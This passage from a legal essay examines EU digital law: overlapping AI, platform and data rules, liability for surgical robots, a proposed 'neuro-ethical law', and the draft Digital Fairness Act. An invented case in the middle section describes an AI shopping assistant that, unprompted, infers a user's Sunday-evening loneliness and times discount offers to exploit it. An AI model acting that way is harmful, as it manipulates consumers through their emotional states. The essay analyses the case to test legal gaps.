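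Companies and regulators have a more practical complaint, which is that the laws are numerous and hard to implement. Renaissance Numérique's *Numérique : l'urgence d'une interrégulation efficace* (2025), a note from a French think tank, makes this point about the laws of 2022 to 2024. It also finds that a wider variety of French authorities are now responsible for digital regulation, and that their cooperation needs steering. MediaLaws' *Two pillars, one ecosystem* raises the question of whether the AI Act, the DSA, the GDPR and several neighbouring laws form a coherent system or together put European AI at a competitive disadvantage.

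The chatbot example supports a narrower criticism. Most of the network's duties do not conflict, because it can disclose that the chatbot is a machine, document its model and also offer suggestions without profiling. But it has to do similar risk assessments twice, and it does not know which authority will accept which document. The gap for standalone chatbots is harder to defend, because the law treats the same harm differently depending on how the service is built.

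### Medical robots and the case for layered laws

Sénéchal (2023), in *Quelles responsabilités pour le recours à l'IA dans l'exploitation du robot ?*, gives a reason to want several laws at once. She considers surgical robots that use AI, which would be both medical devices and AI systems, potentially high-risk ones. They would fall under the AI Act and the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, and perhaps also under the General Product Safety Regulation of 2023. She observes that EU laws imposing preventive duties on the developers and professional users of AI are multiplying. She regards the effect on liability as positive, because these laws specify in advance how firms must make extremely complex products, and this leads to rules of evidence that favour victims when something goes wrong.

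A surgical robot might injure a patient because its guidance software marked the wrong place to cut. The patient would have no access to the code, and the software might come from a different company or run on a remote server. Sénéchal explains that the proposed revision of the product liability rules also counted a connected digital service as a component of the product. The patient could claim from the robot's manufacturer or from the maker of the defective component. The manufacturer would have to disclose relevant evidence, and in some circumstances a court could presume the defect or its causal link to the injury.

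The directive adopted in 2024 makes the connection with preventive law explicit. A court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, though the maker can rebut this presumption. Suppose the AI Act required the robot's maker to keep logs and test its training data, and the maker did neither. The patient may be able to use that failure to prove the defect without explaining how the software went wrong. Each further safety law adds requirements that a claimant can check.

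The same article also describes a drawback of layering laws. In 2022 the Commission had proposed a second directive, on fault-based liability for AI, which would have eased victims' burden of proof against developers and professional users such as hospitals. It borrowed its definitions from the unfinished AI Act, so, as Sénéchal pointed out, the institutions could not negotiate the directive until they had agreed on the Act. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, leaving victims without one of the two instruments her account relied on.

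Her argument also works better for patients than for voters. Product liability does not cover a missed vote. The DSA lets users seek compensation for damage caused by a breach of its duties, but a voter would struggle to put a figure on the loss. As Ho-Dac notes, the AI Act focuses on compliance and public enforcement and leaves private claims to other laws. For the chatbot, the stronger argument for layering the laws is that each applies at a different stage. Testing the model before release cannot show how the network will later rank and promote its answers, and a yearly review of the network comes too late to affect how a supplier trained the model.

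### The Digital Omnibus

The EU has since amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The amendment postpones the duties for high-risk systems in listed areas such as employment and credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. This also delays the benefit that Sénéchal described. A patient injured by a surgical robot in 2027 can still point to a breach of medical device law, but not to a breach of the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

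A less noticed change allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where EU product legislation already gives equivalent protection of health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the amending text published by the Council of the European Union, the Commission must specify the products and requirements concerned. This keeps the layers of regulation and removes only the repeated work, provided that the Commission interprets "equivalent" strictly. Medical device law, for example, has long dealt with physical safety but much less with discrimination by software.

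The mechanism applies only to the product laws listed in Section A of Annex I to the AI Act. The DSA is not a product law and is not listed there. The social network therefore cannot use the mechanism to merge its two risk assessments, and the presumption that would let it merge them is still in a recital.

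## Manipulation of consumers by digital services: the proposal for a neuro-ethical law

Digital services can steer people even with true information, by choosing when and how they see it. Sénéchal has worked on this problem since 2023 with Sabine Bernheim-Desvaux, a law professor who was at the University of Angers when they began. They are asking whether consumers need a "neuro-ethical law", a body of rules that would protect people from digital influence on their minds.

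### The eight workshops

In *Towards the Emergence of Neuro-ethical Law*, the programme for the project, Bernheim-Desvaux and Sénéchal begin by observing that the DSA, the GDPR, the AI Act (then a draft) and new French rules on influencers all treat the manipulation of users as a risk and address it with new bans and duties of care. The programme also covers cases where an algorithm pushes people towards a behaviour without their noticing and without its designers having planned it. The two professors approach the subject through consumer law because so many of the new rules protect consumers.

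They planned eight workshops in Paris, with about 45 speakers.

| Stage | Workshop | Planned speakers included |
|---|---|---|
| How influence works | Neuroscience and neuropsychology (21 September 2023) | A neurosurgeon, a developmental psychologist, a sociologist |
| | Influence techniques in software (9 November 2023) | Computer scientists from Inria and the CNRS |
| | Effects on consumers (7 December 2023) | Researchers in marketing, psychology and economics |
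| Existing rules | Practices already regulated (18 January 2024) | The president of a consumer group, the head of an e-commerce federation |
| | Dark patterns (29 February 2024) | Consumer and media regulators, the employers' federation MEDEF |
| | Generative AI and commercial influence (4 April 2024) | The head of AI at the CNIL, the French data protection authority |
| Whether new law is needed | Existing legal tools and their effectiveness (23 May 2024) | Law professors, a computer scientist, a magistrate |
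| | Whether to establish a neuro-ethical law (20 June 2024) | Law professors, a computer scientist, a member of the French human rights commission |

Canal-U, a French academic video platform, has a section for each workshop. The sixth workshop had a vaguer title in the programme and became a session on generative AI.

### The 2025 book

The results appeared in 2025 as *Vers un droit neuro-éthique ?* ("Towards a neuro-ethical law?"), published by IRJS Éditions. The two professors edited the book, and others contributed chapters. The NeuroTech's *Mind and the Machine*, a page from a European university alliance for neurotechnology, describes the two as co-writers. Cécile Pellegrini and Marion Ho-Dac wrote a chapter on whether EU law on "neuro-digital" influence can be effective internationally, but Pellegrini's staff page at UCLy gives only the reference for it.

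In their introduction, the editors argue that digital techniques of influence are unique because they are "automated, personalized, scalable and inexpensive", and that AI understands the individual better and adapts faster to their behaviour. Older forms of selling had some of these features. A good salesperson reads a customer's mood but serves one customer at a time, while a television advertisement reaches millions of people but is the same for everyone. Software can be as personal as a salesperson and reach as many people as a television advertisement, at almost no cost per customer.

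This is a good reason to regulate how firms design such systems, since a single design decision affects every customer. But it doesn't show that the influence is strong, because a nudge that is personal and easy to deliver may still be weak. The size of the effect is a question for the psychologists and economists at the first three workshops.

According to Sénéchal's biography for the 2026 CPDP panel, the project produced proposals for the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), the planned EU consumer law on unfair digital practices, but the biography does not list them. The NeuroTech describes the book's proposals only in general terms, as a framework that would increase transparency and strengthen individual autonomy while treating neurotechnologies as useful innovations. Neither description links the editors to a particular article of the DFA.

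### A shopping assistant that sells by mood

An invented case shows the limits of the existing rules. Léa uses an online clothes shop's app, which has an AI assistant. From her messages, past purchases and waking hours, the assistant infers that she is lonely on most Sunday evenings and that she buys more then. At 11 pm one Sunday, it offers her a €180 coat for €144 until midnight. The discount and the deadline are genuine. Nobody at the shop instructed the assistant to look for loneliness, but it found the pattern while optimising for sales.

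Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans an AI system only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
- The person therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
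- The result is significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to be.

Léa sees the offer but not the reason for its timing, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the technique is subliminal. "Purposefully" is an awkward word for software that found the pattern by itself. The shop's sales records might show that she would not have bought the coat on a Tuesday, but she knew the price, the product and the deadline, so it is hard to say she could not make an informed decision. The case fails most clearly on harm, because buying a coat she can afford does not harm her significantly. Under the Act's recitals, harm can build up over time, so years of such purchases might qualify. But common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation under the recitals, so the answer depends again on consumer law.

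Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, whatever technique they use. Again, the ban applies only where the system materially distorts behaviour and significant harm is at least reasonably likely. The listed vulnerabilities do not include loneliness on a Sunday evening. The Act's rules on emotion recognition do not help Léa either, since they cover only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and ban such inference only in workplaces and schools.

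Article 25 of the DSA forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It has no threshold of significant harm, but it applies only to online platforms, and a shop that sells only its own clothes is not one. Even if Léa had used a marketplace, Article 25(2) would still exclude practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) or the GDPR already covers. The UCPD covers nearly everything a trader does to sell to a consumer, so on a broad reading of "covered" the exclusion removes most commercial dark patterns from the article's scope.

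The DSA also limits targeted advertising on online platforms. Article 26(3) bans advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health or religion. Article 28(2) bans any advertisement based on profiling if the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. These bans don't cover the shop's promotion of its own coat, because the DSA defines an advertisement as a message that someone pays the platform to promote.

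The 2005 UCPD fits the case best. Its general clause bans practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to distort materially the average consumer's economic behaviour. Inducing a €144 purchase can count as material distortion. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions. The directive also bans aggressive practices, and one factor is whether the trader knowingly exploits a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. A recent bereavement would meet that description more easily than a lonely evening. Under either rule, an authority would have to find out why the assistant chose that hour and show that the choice was likely to affect purchases, but the shop holds the data needed to do this.

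The GDPR applies earlier, when the assistant infers the mood. The inference is personal data, so the shop needs a legal ground such as consent, and it must use the data fairly and explain its purpose. Léa may also object to direct marketing at any time, after which the shop must stop the offers and the profiling behind them. To use this right, she has to know she is being profiled, and she can hardly learn that from a line about "personalised offers" in a privacy notice.

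Small changes to the facts bring in rules that the original offer escapes:

| Change to the facts | Rule that then applies |
|---|---|
| The coat still costs €144 the next day | UCPD blacklist, which bans false claims that an offer is about to end |
| The assistant infers that Léa has depression | GDPR, which treats this as health data and normally requires her explicit consent |
| Léa is 15, and a brand pays a marketplace to target her using her profile | DSA, Article 28(2), if the marketplace is reasonably certain of her age |
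| Léa is deep in debt, and the assistant exploits this to keep selling to her on credit | AI Act, Article 5(1)(b), if the resulting harm is significant |

The UCPD and the GDPR both apply to Léa's assistant, but through broad standards, and she can't predict how a court would use them. CFG, a Brussels think tank, therefore overstates the gap when it argues that most personalised recommendation and advertising systems are "effectively unregulated" because they fall outside the AI Act's high-risk categories.

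### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission published its proposal for the DFA on 11 November 2026. It would repeal the UCPD, move its substance into a regulation and add a chapter on digital fairness. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) noted the day after publication. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force.

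Article 10 of the proposal would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. It borrows much of its wording from Article 25 of the DSA but applies to every trader with an online interface, including Léa's shop. A new blacklist names ten dark patterns that are always unfair, including fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. The Commission could extend the list without new legislation. A genuine offer sent at a well-chosen hour doesn't resemble those examples, so Léa would probably have to rely on the general ban and persuade a court that the timing of an offer is part of how a trader operates an interface.

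In its 2025 consultation, the Commission asked about targeted advertising that exploits personal problems or "negative mental states", according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). The preferred option in the impact assessment included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this ban is missing from Article 12, which largely extends the DSA's two advertising limits to other traders. Article 13 restricts personalised prices for vulnerable consumers, but only where harm is reasonably likely and the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the person is vulnerable. If the assistant estimates a 70% chance that Léa is lonely, the shop can argue that it doesn't know this with reasonable certainty.

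Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome that Article 5(3) recognises vulnerability arising from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability. But that provision takes its wording from the UCPD's rule on aggressive practices, so the circumstance must again be grave enough to impair judgment. That standard is hard to meet for tiredness or a bad mood, the states an assistant can most easily detect and use.

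Article 17 mainly requires an off switch for addictive features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and some AI interactions. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the digital rights network EDRi, objects that this leaves people to protect themselves from practices that companies test and profit from. The Commission considered switching such features off by default but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Among consultation respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in. Her criticism is especially strong if Bernheim-Desvaux and Sénéchal are right that some influence works below awareness, because people won't look for a way to switch off a feature whose influence they haven't noticed.

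### Desmoulin's doubts about neuro-rights

Some scholars would go further than consumer law and create neuro-rights, new human rights for the brain and mind. Abecassis (2025), in *Penser nos droits*, lists cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity as examples. In 2021 UNESCO's bioethics committee proposed a right to cerebral integrity. This right would give people control over their mental states and brain data, so that nobody could read or alter them to condition a person without that person's prior consent.

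Sonia Desmoulin, a law researcher at the CNRS who was on the programme for the last workshop, doubts that such rights are needed. In *Les neurodroits*, a talk on patients with brain stimulation devices, Desmoulin (2025) examined the proposed right to psychological continuity, which would protect a person's identity from changes they had not agreed to. Patients normally consent to the treatment, and if they don't, criminal law and the right to mental integrity already protect them. She cited Susie Alegre's argument that lawyers should test the limits of existing rights before asking for new ones, because asking for a new right implies that the old ones do not cover the problem.

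She also asked what the new right would protect. People change their opinions and priorities throughout their lives, and a right to continuity should not oblige them to stay the same. An individual right depends on someone claiming it, and a patient whose wishes have shifted under electrical stimulation may not want to. It is unclear how a court would separate the patient's "true" will from the altered one.

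Unlike these patients, a consumer like Léa has not agreed to an assistant that looks for her loneliest hour, and she doesn't know that it does. Consent therefore doesn't settle her case as it might settle a patient's. Yet a neuro-right would help her very little, because she would have to discover the influence and then prove that her wish for the coat was not really hers. This makes Desmoulin's second objection even stronger for consumers.

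It has much less force against duties placed on traders, which an authority can enforce without waiting for a complaint. The 2023 programme refers mainly to prohibitions and duties of care of this kind. A neuro-ethical law built from them would not need to create neuro-rights, and Desmoulin herself calls for a better balance between individual rights and rules that bind everyone. In *Le droit à l'intégrité cérébrale*, Desmoulin-Canselier (2023) also credited the proponents of new rights with drawing attention to the limits of existing ones, and named neuromarketing as one of the threats to autonomy. In October 2026 she co-organised a Paris colloquium on the brain and the law. The colloquium programme, ICP's *Le cerveau, la personne* (2026), lists a talk by Sénéchal on protecting the "immature" brains of minors, but gives only its title.

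### Enforcing the old rules or adding new ones

Businesses raise a more practical objection. Goutbeek (2025), in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that EU law already addresses these harms. The GAP (2025), another respondent, pointed out that the UCPD already bans false claims of urgency and that existing law treats slipping extra items into a basket as manipulative. It placed confirm-shaming (wording a refusal so that the user feels guilty) under the DSA. It also considered "vulnerable user" too broad a concept to apply and noted that similar practices exist offline.

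The Commission's review gives this view some support. According to the explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the review found that the UCPD and two related directives were still relevant and necessary, and that their broad principles had given businesses regulatory certainty. It also found gaps and legal uncertainties. Confirm-shaming is an example of the latter, because the exclusion in Article 25(2) may leave a shop's use of it to the UCPD, under which an authority has to prove unfairness case by case.

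Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often bans deceptive design, but replies that the bans have not stopped it and that complex legal assessments have produced poor results. Much of the DFA is thus an attempt to enforce the old rules better. A blacklist makes enforcement easier, since the authority need only show that the trader used a listed pattern. Turning the directive into a regulation also helps, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. The Commission could then fine a trader up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain infringements that affect much of the Union.

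That still leaves practices like the one in Léa's case, which are too unusual for a blacklist and too hard to prove under a general clause. The French human rights commission, CNCDH (2026), has suggested banning some harmful design practices outright and presuming others to be harmful until the company proves otherwise. If timing offers by inferred emotion were presumed harmful, the shop would have to explain its assistant's behaviour, which only the shop has the data to do. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, add that manipulative designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement. If so, firms will keep inventing new ones, and a fixed list will always be somewhat out of date.

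### The questions for the May 2026 panel

Six months before the Commission's proposal, Sénéchal moderated a CPDP panel on whether the GDPR and the DFA should move towards a neuro-ethical law. The speakers included a designer from the CNIL, a researcher on dark patterns and an official from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data. The published description lists four questions, including which data AI agents and brain-computer interfaces process and how the DFA should regulate interface design. It gives no answers, so it does not show what Sénéchal concluded.

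Another question was whether the amendments to the GDPR in the Digital Omnibus should include rules on systemic risks for consumers. The GDPR mostly governs what a firm does with the data of identifiable people. A rule on systemic risk would also cover the combined effect if thousands of shops bought the same mood-reading assistant. The DSA's duty to assess systemic risks does not apply to shops like Léa's. But the Commission presented the omnibus as a simplification, and such a rule would add a duty.

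The remaining question was whether the AI Act's technical standards could serve as a model for fair design under the GDPR and the DFA. They would work well for some dark patterns. For example, a standard could require that refusing an offer take no more clicks than accepting it, which anyone could check in seconds. It is much harder to write a test for when a well-timed offer becomes unfair, for the same reason that engineers struggle to test software for discrimination. A standard could avoid that difficulty by regulating the system's inputs. It might forbid an assistant to use inferred emotions to choose whom to contact and when, and an auditor with access to the system could check for that without judging whether Léa really wanted the coat.
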